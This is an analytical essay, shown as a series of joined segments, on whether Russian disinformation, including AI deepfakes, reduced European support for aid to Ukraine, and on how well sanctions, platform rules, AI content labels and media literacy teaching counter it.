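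This fall came from the United States, whose military aid dropped by about €17 billion. That is roughly three times the total decline, because other donors replaced around two-thirds of the cut. In 2025, financial and humanitarian aid was about 5% below its average but still higher than in 2022 or 2023.

German aid kept rising while German public support fell. Small Wars Journal's *The Kremlin’s Cognitive Assault on Europe* (2026) puts German military aid at €2 billion in 2022, €5.4 billion in 2023 and €8 billion in 2024. Vlahčević Lisinski, in *It’s not just missiles that are hitting Kyiv*, gives €9 billion for 2025, and Katola gives €11.5 billion for 2026. The sources may not all count the same kinds of aid, but the upward trend is clear.

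In eastern Europe the gap is reversed. Poles are still more willing than Germans to have the EU pay for weapons, yet eastern Europe's share of European military aid fell from 17% in 2022 to 2% in 2025. This may be partly because countries there had already given away their old Soviet tanks.

All these totals depend on when an analyst counts the money. *Między deklaracjami a przelewami. Niemiecka pomoc dla Ukrainy* (2026), by the Polish state-funded think tank OSW, cites an official German figure of €57.8 billion in military aid up to September 2026, which includes money set aside for future years. *Europe Struggles to Sustain Support for Ukraine* (Berry, 2026) notes that the EU had paid out only about €15 billion of its €90 billion loan by mid-October.

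Berry also points out that Ukraine's needs are growing. Analysts warned in late 2025 that Ukraine's 2026 budget greatly underestimated military costs, and in the summer Zelensky asked the EU to bring forward loan money meant for 2027. Aid can therefore rise in euros and still cover a smaller share of those needs.

Governments have kept paying partly because most European leaders now think their own countries' security depends on Ukraine's survival. They also expect voters to make funding Ukraine harder later. According to První zprávy, Friedrich Merz and other leaders want to write long-term funding for Ukraine into the EU's next seven-year budget while it is still politically possible, with a French presidential election due in April 2027.

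### Other reasons for the decline

The change of government in Washington is by far the most important reason aid fell. Trump had promised a different policy, so deepfakes are not needed to explain why he carried it out.

Changes of government explain much less about European opinion. Several more ordinary causes are possible in most of Europe, starting with the economy. Berry describes weak economies that strain national budgets, and parties hostile to Ukraine that exploit the strain. People whose rent has gone up may want their government to spend less abroad even if they have never seen a fake.

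Support for Ukraine in Poland fell most sharply in 2024 and 2025, but several other things changed around the same time. Polish farmers and hauliers had blocked the Ukrainian border in late 2023 and early 2024, and an old dispute had flared up over exhuming Polish victims of wartime massacres in Volhynia. Both main candidates in the 2025 presidential election proposed cutting payments to Ukrainian refugees, and in August the new president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed an extension of those payments. Ukrainska Pravda describes these events but says the survey doesn't show that they caused the fall.

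People also get tired of a long war, especially when the front hardly moves. Ukrainian successes in 2022 encouraged Western governments to send more powerful weapons, but a slow war of attrition produces few such successes. Berry writes that Zelensky's demands for more money and rapid EU membership sometimes annoy even his strongest supporters.

Fear of a wider war is another possible cause. In eastern Germany, 70% of people worry about escalation with Russia and half think German support has gone too far, according to Small Wars Journal. Russia encourages that fear, but Germans could also fear its thousands of nuclear weapons without any encouragement. Russian sabotage could add to the fear. Hryniv (2026), in *Russia intensifies shadow war to undermine support for Ukraine*, says that Western officials have linked Russia to 191 acts of sabotage, arson and disruption since the invasion. Hryniv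 does not measure their effect on opinion, and the attacks might make people angrier with Russia instead.

### Why matching trends prove little

Disinformation has grown since 2022 while support for Ukraine has fallen, but this correlation doesn't show that disinformation caused the fall. Anything that rose steadily over those years would match the fall equally well, including things unlikely to have caused it, such as the number of EU sanctions packages.

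Disinformation may also be a response to European support for Ukraine. Storm-1516 turned to France and Germany when Europe took over the cost of the war, so higher German spending could have attracted more disinformation and, separately, annoyed German taxpayers. Disinformation and public discontent would then rise together even if the fakes persuaded no one.

Disinformation also works through the other possible causes of the decline. An invented story about refugees and pensions will be most effective where people already resent paying for refugees. It may then be impossible to say what percentage of the decline is due to disinformation and what percentage to refugees, because the story would have had no effect without the resentment.

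Comparing countries doesn't strengthen the case that disinformation reduced support for Ukraine. France and Germany were the main targets of Storm-1516 in 2025, yet up to spring 2026 support fell slightly less in both than in the EU as a whole, and much less than in Poland or Belgium. If disinformation drove opinion, support would probably have fallen more in the countries targeted most. This doesn't prove that the fakes failed, because other Russian operations target Poland, and support in France might have fallen even less without the fakes.

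The German fall also seems too large for Storm-1516 to explain. Thirteen points is nearly eight million of Germany's roughly 60 million voters. The rough calculation in the previous section estimated that Storm-1516's stories changed about 55,000 minds in France and Germany together. Even if that guess is ten times too low, it leaves almost all of the fall unexplained. Other operations, and politicians who repeat their themes, could have changed more minds, but they would have to have changed a great many more to explain the fall.

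#### Studies that could separate the causes

A better study would survey the same people before and after a campaign and find out which of them saw it. Suppose that support for aid falls from 60% to 49% among those who saw the fakes, and from 60% to 51% among similar people who did not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(49 − 60) − (51 − 60) = −2 percentage points

Prices, battlefield news and general weariness affect both groups, so they largely cancel out. The method assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the fakes. That assumption is doubtful if people in the first group follow pro-Russian influencers, because they may have been turning against aid anyway.

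Researchers can make a fairer comparison when exposure to disinformation changes on a date unrelated to the war. If a platform removes a network of fake accounts on such a date, for example, they can compare the network's former audience with everyone else. After the EU banned RT and Sputnik, traffic to websites run by Rossiya Segodnya, the state company that owns Sputnik, fell by 74% on average, according to a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. But the ban followed the invasion so closely that its effect on opinion is hard to separate from the invasion's.

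Small effects are also hard to detect. A pollster needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in support for aid, if both groups are split about evenly. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point takes nearly four million per group. Surveying the same people twice reduces these numbers, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people can miss an effect large enough to decide a close election.

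In *Cause for concern*, a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, Hoyle and Šlerka (2024) pass on similar advice from Johana Kotisova of the University of Amsterdam. She recommends combining surveys with interviews, focus groups and experiments that follow people's opinions over time. Interviews alone are not enough, because people often don't know what shaped their views.

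### The factory at Grossenhain

Jerry Landrum, an instructor at the US Army War College, concludes in Small Wars Journal that Russian talking points entered the debate over a German factory that would have supplied Ukraine, and prevented it from being built. In 2023 Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, planned the factory in Grossenhain, a small town in Saxony. The town council wrote to the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, asking him to block it. The AfD held a rally and organised a petition that rejected "a further economic-military use" of the local workforce. Rheinmetall dropped the plan.

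Landrum's evidence is what local politicians said. Kerstin Lauterbach, a town councillor, imagined that Putin felt "squeezed" as NATO moved closer. André Wendt of the AfD said that Western support was "putting us all at risk". Both remarks resemble statements by Russian officials. Sebastian Fischer of the centre-right CDU said it was difficult to explain to people why they should support Ukraine. His remark hardly resembles those statements, and sounds more like the complaint of a politician who had tried to explain the case for support.

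Landrum doesn't establish that these people got their ideas from Russian disinformation, that they would otherwise have accepted the factory, or that their opposition decided the matter. All three must be true for disinformation to have stopped the factory. The article names no Russian website, video, account or payment connected with Grossenhain. Germans argued about NATO's expansion long before 2022, and residents may oppose an arms factory because it could explode, bring lorries through the town or become a target in a war. Rheinmetall may also have had commercial reasons for going elsewhere, which the article doesn't discuss.

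Landrum is more cautious about elections and says there is no way to prove whether Russian influence helped the AfD's rise. The same caution should apply to the factory. Its loss also did not stop German aid from growing by nearly half between 2023 and 2024.

A researcher could test the case by comparing Grossenhain with towns that accepted arms factories. If Russian themes were equally common there, they probably did not decide the outcome. Hacked files like those from the Social Design Agency might also help if they showed that its staff targeted Grossenhain before the council wrote its letter.

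Hoyle and Šlerka describe a Czech case in which influence is easier to trace. Aeronet, a Czech-language website that the country's security service had identified as a channel for Russian propaganda, accused the government of letting foreigners profit from Czech lithium. Mainstream parties took up the accusation, parliament held an extraordinary session, and Andrej Babiš's party, ANO, won the 2017 election. The link from the website to parliament is fairly convincing, but the link to the election result is much less so, because voters had many other reasons to choose Babiš. The case also had nothing to do with Ukraine, although it suggests that Russian material does best when it is tied to a domestic quarrel.

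### What experts conclude

Hoyle and Šlerka wrote their paper to challenge the view that Russian disinformation was failing in the West. They look for its influence in public figures and media repeating Russian claims, in opinion polls, and in behaviour. They find plenty of examples, but admit that without a measurement from before a campaign, nobody can know how far the campaign moved opinion.

Hoyle and Šlerka's polling evidence shows that false claims spread. In September 2022 YouGov asked whether Ukrainians had been committing genocide against ethnic Russians before the invasion. In Greece 39% thought this probably or definitely true, as did 34% in Hungary and 21% in Italy. Hoyle and Šlerka put the figure at around one in three for all three countries, which is wrong for Italy. In most of the 25 countries surveyed, belief in such claims was nearer 10%.

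A person's politics can also lead to a belief rather than result from it. In Serbia, 64% of respondents blamed Western actors for the war in autumn 2022, but Daniel Sunter, a Serbian security analyst, told Hoyle and Šlerka that hostility to the West there was old and deep. A Serb who already distrusted NATO would have been ready to believe the Russian account.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had the same difficulty judging its own work. While it was running influence operations in France, favourable views of the Soviet Union there rose from 25% to 35% between 1964 and 1966, and favourable views of the United States fell from 52% to 22% between 1964 and early 1967. But the Vietnam War was also turning French people against the United States, and President de Gaulle had just visited Moscow. The historian Christopher Andrew, who studied the KGB's files, thought its operations might have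 had some influence but not a decisive one.

In *Fighting Disinformation in a Dangerous Year*, a RUSI commentary from early 2024, Oana Lungescu cites a study of false claims in Germany, Italy and Bulgaria, where people had more doubts about military aid than the EU average. Lungescu says a causal link between the claims and the doubts is hard to establish. Even the correlation depends on the poll, as Germans were slightly more favourable than the EU average in Eurobarometer in both 2022 and 2026.

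Lungescu also reports on leaked Kremlin documents about France. Putin's aides wanted to increase "the fear of World War III" and the number of people unwilling to pay for another country's war. In June 2023 a Kremlin strategist ordered a 200-character comment in the voice of a middle-aged French person who thought support for Ukraine was a "stupid adventure". Like the Social Design Agency's reports, these documents are evidence of Russia's aims but not of its effect on French opinion.

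In 2023, Chatham House found little evidence that Russian disinformation had achieved much strategically inside Ukraine after February 2022, despite an intensive campaign. Ukrainians had faced such methods since 2014, and their government had spent years preparing. Russian agencies had also greatly exaggerated the success of their operations to the Kremlin, which may have encouraged Putin to invade.

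Chatham House thought Russia had done better abroad, especially outside the West, where many governments would not condemn the invasion. In Western countries, it said the idea that resisting Russia leads inevitably to escalation and perhaps nuclear war was a "crippling constraint" on aid. A president can spread that idea on television as easily as a fake account can. Western leaders also had their own intelligence and reasons to fear a nuclear power, so their hesitation doesn't show that disinformation persuaded them.

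These assessments differ less than they seem to. Chatham House and Hoyle and Šlerka think Russian ideas have entered Western debate, and they give good examples, but neither has measured how much less aid Ukraine received as a result. Both also wrote before AI fakes became common, so they say little about what deepfakes have added.

### Hungary's election in April 2026

Hungary is an unusual test because its governing party, Fidesz, used AI to campaign on weariness with Ukraine. According to Vlahčević Lisinski, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fidesz used AI-generated images, synthetic newsreaders and deepfake endorsements on TikTok, as well as material on X and Telegram. Fidesz lost the election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 of the 199 seats and ended 16 years of Fidesz rule under Viktor Orbán.

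The election result doesn't establish Vlahčević Lisinski's conclusion that voters saw through the lies. Hungarians were choosing a government after 16 years of the same one, and many may have cared more about prices, hospitals or corruption than about Ukraine. The campaign could also have won Fidesz some votes even though the party lost. The result does show that a party with the resources of a government, AI tools and an anti-Ukrainian message can still lose by a wide margin.

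The polls make Hungary look less like a victory over propaganda. Hungarian support for EU-financed weapons for Ukraine fell by 23 points between 2022 and spring 2026, to 34%, the largest drop in the table. Years of government hostility to Ukraine may have turned many Hungarians against arming it, even though it did not persuade them to re-elect Orbán. But support fell by a similar amount in Slovakia, from a similar starting point, so other causes are possible.

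The change of government has not settled Hungary's policy either. In April, after Orbán's defeat, DW expected European leaders to resist aid less. By late November, according to První zprávy, Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic were seeking full or partial exemptions from paying into a new aid package.

Fidesz's campaign also differed from a Russian influence operation, even where the messages matched. A governing party campaigns under its own name, has access to broadcasters and can turn its message into policy. Voters know what it wants and can remove it. Storm-1516 has a much smaller audience and no power over a foreign budget, but its readers may mistake an invented local newspaper for a disinterested source. Fidesz's defeat is therefore only indirect evidence about Russian fakes. The defeat makes it harder to believe that a covert campaign with fewer resources could swing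 a national election by a large margin, but changing the result of a close election might take only a few thousand votes.

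## What can governments, platforms and the public do about it?

According to Ward, McManus wants Western allies to coordinate more closely, spend more on detecting manipulated material and make the public more aware of the problem. In May 2026, a month after the launch, the Henry Jackson Society published more detailed proposals for the United Kingdom. Ivanov (2026), in *Governing the Machine*, recommends:

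- using AI to find and analyse disinformation, with people checking the results and deciding what to do
- state-funded training for teachers and lecturers
- a compulsory weekly class on disinformation, social media and AI for every pupil and student
- "radical transparency" from governments, platforms and AI developers, including mandatory labels on AI content
- constant review of these policies and sustained investment in them.

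Both reports recommend better detection and a better-informed public. Ivanov focuses on the audience because AI keeps making disinformation cheaper and "efforts to control supply alone are unlikely to succeed". Ivanov adds that broad restrictions endanger free expression and that governments have struggled to enforce them. By contrast, *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, argues for disrupting hostile actors.

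Nobody can stop Russia from making fakes, since free video generators run on ordinary computers. But fakes must reach people to have an effect, and an account with many followers or a website with regular readers takes longer to replace than a video. Limiting distribution may therefore work better than Ivanov's argument about supply suggests.

### Sanctions on the organisers

In October 2024, the EU created a sanctions list for Russian "hybrid" activities, including disinformation. It freezes the assets of everyone on the list, forbids EU citizens and companies to give them money, and bars listed individuals from entering the EU. The list had 80 people and 20 organisations when foreign ministers extended the measures to October 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the EU sanctioned another 30 people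 and one organisation for undermining democracy, stability or security on Russia's behalf, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

Britain had sanctioned 106 people and organisations for Russian information warfare by mid-July 2026, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia’s Information War Against the West* (2026). It sanctioned more than half of them on one day in May, including 49 employees of the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelgänger.

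The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* gives one example of sanctions having a visible effect. In December 2025 Britain sanctioned Euromore and Golos, two supposedly independent news sites, and both stopped operating regularly. Two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, then took over their work, and Britain sanctioned those in May 2026. The replacements operated for up to five months before Britain acted, although they probably had to build a new readership.

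Sanctions have not stopped Storm-1516. At the end of 2024, the United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which had financed John Mark Dougan's websites. Storm-1516's false claims about France and Germany more than doubled the following year, though the operation might have made even more without the sanctions.

A designer in Moscow who is paid in roubles has little to lose from an asset freeze in London, but sanctions may do more damage to companies that need foreign customers. In November 2025, for example, Britain sanctioned AEZA Group, which had provided internet hosting for the Social Design Agency's campaigns. Naming junior employees could also make their jobs less attractive to people who hope to work or travel in the West, though nobody seems to have measured this.

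McManus's first recommendation is closer coordination, which matters because a company that only Britain has sanctioned can still do business in France. In July 2026 Britain and the EU imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions and jointly blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. On the same day Britain sanctioned ten people behind Rybar, a media company that spreads false stories about Ukraine. Governments also share analysis. For example, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation wrote a joint report on Ukraine's EU membership.

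### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create for elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine platforms that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) writes in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* that X must therefore identify and block Storm-1516's propaganda. This overstates X's duty, because most disinformation is legal and the Act does not order platforms to remove legal posts. X could instead close fake accounts or change its recommendation system so that fewer people see the propaganda.

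In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, partly because X had restricted researchers' access to public data. The following month, the Commission extended its investigation to X's recommendation systems. The fine is weak evidence that the law reduces the spread of fakes, because it did not penalise X for hosting disinformation. Better access to data would at least let researchers measure how many people see the fakes.

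#### Telegram, the Balkans and the United States

Vlahčević Lisinski says that stories on X move to Telegram within hours. The European Commission has not designated Telegram as a very large platform, and Telegram has not signed the EU's code of practice on disinformation or given users a way to report disinformation. The Ukrainian Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law found that Telegram blocks some sanctioned Russian channels only partially and others not at all. Copies of these channels with slightly different names carry the same material.

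Telegram still has basic duties under the Act, such as acting on reports of illegal content. Designation would add a duty to reduce wider risks, but it would not solve the problem of duplicate channels. Telegram could block copies as they appear, much as Britain sanctioned Euroview, but setting up a new channel takes even less work than setting up a new website.

EU candidate countries in the Western Balkans do not have to apply the Act, and Vlahčević Lisinski says they have little capacity to monitor AI-made content. The same story about wasted aid can suggest to French and German voters that their governments are squandering money on Ukraine, and to Balkan audiences that the EU cannot keep its promises, including its promise to admit them. The region gives Ukraine much less aid than France or Germany do, so disinformation there poses a smaller direct threat to the supply of weapons. But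 Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia belong to NATO, and McManus's report is about NATO members.

Vlahčević Lisinski also sees a gap in the United States, where platforms have no equivalent obligations. The Act narrows this gap by covering American companies' services to users in the EU. It doesn't apply when an American influencer repeats a Storm-1516 story to Americans on X, but X has duties under it when Europeans see the post. The larger difficulty may be political, because the Trump administration portrays European digital regulation as protectionism.

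### Labels on AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for obvious art and satire.

These duties became binding on 2 August 2026, according to Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). Daws' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (2026) confirms that they were in effect by the next day. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the date as 2 December. Generators already on the market probably had until December to start marking their output, while the other duties applied from August, which would explain the difference. All the duties were in force by early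 December 2026 in either case.

The Social Design Agency will not obey a European law that requires it to label its deepfakes, and its staff can use a free generator and remove the watermark. The law could still help when a propagandist uses a commercial service for convenience, because a platform could detect the watermark and add a warning.

Ivanov supports mandatory labels but considers them "far from sufficient", because people can remove them and a video may influence viewers even when they know it is fake. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky that Ivanov cites, a warning removed only part of a deepfake's effect. Labels also do nothing about forged letters, false captions or actors.

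### Closing accounts

Platforms can close accounts that post fakes, and AI companies can close accounts used to make them. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a Russia-linked operation that used AI to write social media posts and ran a website of copied or misattributed academic material. OpenAI thought the campaign had reached relatively small audiences, so disrupting it probably prevented little harm, though an operation is easier to stop before it has an audience.

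Operators who lose access to one AI service can use another. Vlahčević Lisinski cites an October 2025 OpenAI report that found Russian-linked actors using the Chinese model DeepSeek. The Storm-1516 network had meanwhile begun to run versions of Llama on its own computers, where no company can cut it off.

Platforms can disrupt an influence campaign more by removing an account with a large, established following than by removing a week-old bot. TikTok removed the fake young Polish women's accounts after their videos had gone viral, which stopped the people running them from using that audience again. But many of the influencers who bring Storm-1516's stories to the most people are real people posting under their own names. Unless they break a platform's rules, removing them raises the free-speech problem that Ivanov wants to avoid.

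### Detecting fakes and checking facts

McManus's second recommendation is more money for detection, which could fund better software for analysing pictures and sound. Such software is unreliable on fakes from unfamiliar AI generators and cannot help with fakes made without AI. Campaigns against Western aid still rely heavily on copied logos and forged documents, so governments may get more from investigators who trace these stories to their source.

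Ivanov's proposal is closer to this second approach. AI systems would look for suspicious patterns across large numbers of posts, such as the same story appearing in several languages at once. Compressing a video or refilming it from a screen would not hide such a pattern. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says language models can help find signs of coordination and show how a campaign is built. However, ordinary people also share the same story at the same time when it is in the news, so a person still has to decide whether the activity is deceptive.

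Ivanov argues that human fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of disinformation. That is true of posts, but less true of the claims they make. Storm-1516 made only 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026, or about one every 12 days. A small team could investigate them all. It is harder to find each claim before it spreads and to get the correction to the people who saw the fake, and AI could help with both.

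Several large platforms have replaced or reduced professional fact-checking. X relies on Community Notes, in which users propose corrections and a note appears only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. About one in ten proposed notes becomes visible, according to research Ivanov cites, and notes appear even less often on divisive subjects, which is a serious weakness when the subject is military aid to Ukraine. But the low share does not prove that the system rejects good corrections, because some proposed notes may be wrong or unnecessary.

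### Official rebuttal

Zelensky's quick video reply to the surrender deepfake of March 2022 seems to have worked, but it is unclear how much the reply itself contributed. The fake was crude, his government had warned of it in advance, and he had a large, sympathetic audience. RAND, an American research organisation, considers his messages and those of Ukrainian online influencers crucial to winning early international support. Dan's experiment is better evidence that corrections help, since it found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm deepfakes did to politicians.

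In a more recent case, an anonymous post in Japanese on 1 December 2026 carried the supposed transcript of a call between Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron. In it, they said they wanted the war to continue and discussed ending Russian control of Kaliningrad. Russian state media spread the story, and Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors, who went to the foreign ministry on 4 December. Britain and France issued a joint statement that day denying that the call had taken place.

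By then the story was already diplomatic news, so a faster reply might have reached people first. But a government that immediately denies every anonymous post will draw attention to many that would otherwise disappear. It is also hard to prove that a conversation never happened, and people who distrust both governments have little reason to believe a joint denial. Rebuttals are more convincing when outsiders can check them. For example, when Storm-1516 claimed that Friedrich Merz had injured an airport worker, the airport could say that no such employee existed.

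#### The warning from MI6

Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December. According to the official text, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she said that Russia had taken only 0.3% of Ukraine that year. She added that Russia, frustrated at the front, was attacking civilians and trying "to deter those who support Ukraine". She also described fake air-raid alerts in Kyiv that warned of incoming nuclear attacks.

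The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that the MI6 chief predicted "increased cognitive warfare". She said that Russia was dramatically increasing its "misinformation budget" and that AI would expand personalised manipulation. She cited the "completely fake" story about Burnham and Macron.

Metreweli's explanation resembles McManus's argument that Russia turns to disinformation when the war goes badly. As head of MI6 she may have evidence that outsiders lack, but The Straits Times gives no figure for the budget. The EEAS expected Russia's spending on state-controlled media to rise by only 7% in 2026, though secret operations may have a separate budget. Her example also illustrates personalised AI manipulation poorly, because everyone received the same transcript and nobody has shown that AI wrote it.

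### Advance warnings

A government can warn people about a fake before they see it. In early February 2022 the United States said that Russia was planning to film a staged attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade Ukraine. Russia invaded anyway, but the warning gave journalists a reason to suspect any such video. This approach depends on good intelligence, and if the fake never appears, the public cannot tell whether the warning prevented it or was wrong.

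Another approach is to teach people to recognise techniques that many fakes share, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in 2022 by showing short explanatory videos as advertisements on YouTube. When tested within about a day, viewers were roughly 5% better than a control group at recognising the technique in an example. The improvement was small, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. The study did not show whether viewers believed fewer false stories in the weeks that followed.

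Clark and Lewandowsky found that reminding people that deepfakes exist made them less likely to believe a genuine recording. A campaign that only says "don't trust what you see" could therefore make people doubt real footage from Ukraine. It would be safer to tell people how to check a video, for example by looking for the original on the broadcaster's own website.

### Media literacy teaching

In late 2025, the British communications regulator Ofcom found that 41% of adults online said they had encountered false information, according to the House of Lords Library. Among social media users aged 16 to 34, 65% said they had seen misleading or false news. These figures leave out falsehoods that people believed and may include accurate reports that they disliked.

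Even brief teaching can help people judge headlines. In 2020 Guess and colleagues tested tips that Facebook had given its users on how to spot false news. Reading the tips improved Americans' ability to distinguish mainstream from false headlines by 26.5%, and some of the improvement lasted several weeks. Educated Indians who took part online improved by 17.5%, but people in a mostly rural area of northern India did not improve. Judging headlines is also different from judging a video with a cloned voice.

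Ivanov concedes that existing media literacy programmes have generally not produced "transformative results". One reason is that many are voluntary, so they attract people who already know about the problem. Compulsory classes would reach everyone, but Ivanov also mentions a problem they would not solve. Whether people think a story is accurate has little influence on whether they share it. Someone may share a story about Macron's jet-ski accident because it will amuse their friends.

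The proposed classes would also need many trained teachers. Ivanov wants a designated teacher for every year group, from primary school to university, continually trained by technology companies, journalists and other experts. In one American study from 2024, fewer than 20% of civics teachers had received training that touched on misinformation, and only 2% had received any related to AI. At a large British university, a single lecturer for all first-year students might have to teach several thousand people every week.

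School classes on spotting fakes would come too late for most of the voters who will decide on aid to Ukraine in the next few years, because they have already left school. Classes that teach pupils to look for odd hands or missing blinks would soon be out of date. Teaching pupils to trace a story to its original source would remain useful, and would help with conventional fakes too. Before making the classes compulsory, the government could introduce them in randomly chosen schools and test a year later whether those pupils judged real and false stories better than pupils at other schools.

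### Who decides what is false?

The most obvious danger of these measures is that a government could use them against critics of its policy. Arguing that Ukraine cannot win or that Germany should spend the money at home is not disinformation. When Britain announced sanctions on Rybar in December 2025, the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said they were about state-backed organisations that seek to do harm, not "legitimate debate on contentious issues", according to The Independent's *Yvette Cooper issues sanctions against Russia amid accusations of ‘information warfare’* (2025).

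Cooper's reply works well for the Social Design Agency, whose staff posed as Western newspapers on the orders of Putin's administration, but it is less convincing for people who speak openly. In September 2026 the EU sanctioned Xenia Fedorova, the former head of RT's French channel, for information manipulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Russian hybrid threats* (2026). She may still express her opinions, but European broadcasters can no longer pay her for them. The EU should therefore explain publicly what she did beyond holding views it dislikes.

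Ivanov takes the risk of "state truth-management" seriously and proposes safeguards including published criteria, independent oversight, parliamentary scrutiny and a right of appeal. Ivanov also wants a clear line between threats to national security and legitimate political disagreement. That line is difficult to draw because a government at odds with Russia could describe almost any effective argument against aid as a security threat.

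Platforms have also misjudged what is false. Facebook suppressed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and Twitter restricted a newspaper story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. Both companies later reversed these decisions, but Ivanov thinks the original decisions did lasting damage to public trust in fact-checkers.

Rules about behaviour avoid much of this difficulty, because a platform can ban copied logos, networks of fake accounts and hidden payments from foreign governments without deciding who is right about the war. Lembit Öpik would still be free to say that the West cannot win, but RRN would have to reveal who runs the channel on which he said it. A free country probably has to accept that such rules would not stop a real person from repeating an invented story about Zelensky's yacht.

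Strong measures can also damage trust, even when the threat is real. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election over alleged foreign interference. Ivanov notes that many Romanians still consider the decision unjustified and thinks Russia may have benefited from their loss of trust.

### Publicity for the makers

Exposing a fake can introduce it to people who would never have seen it. In the earlier calculation for the Ukrainian lawmakers' deepfake, far more people were persuaded by the video after a broadcaster exposed it than the video had reached by itself. That calculation uses guessed rates, but the danger exists whenever the correction has a much larger audience than the fake did.

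Publicity can also please the people who made the fake, as the Social Design Agency's folder of results shows. Matryoshka's operators may even want attention from the monitoring organisations they imitate.

Ignoring a fake can also do harm. If journalists had ignored the story of the captured British officers, readers who met it on an obscure website would have found nothing to contradict it. Researchers can warn platforms and other fact-checkers about a small fake privately, and publish only when it spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. When they do publish, they can begin with the facts, explain how they know them and avoid treating the number of views as the number of people persuaded. The agency's staff would have added an article with a headline about "hundreds of millions of viewers" to their folder.
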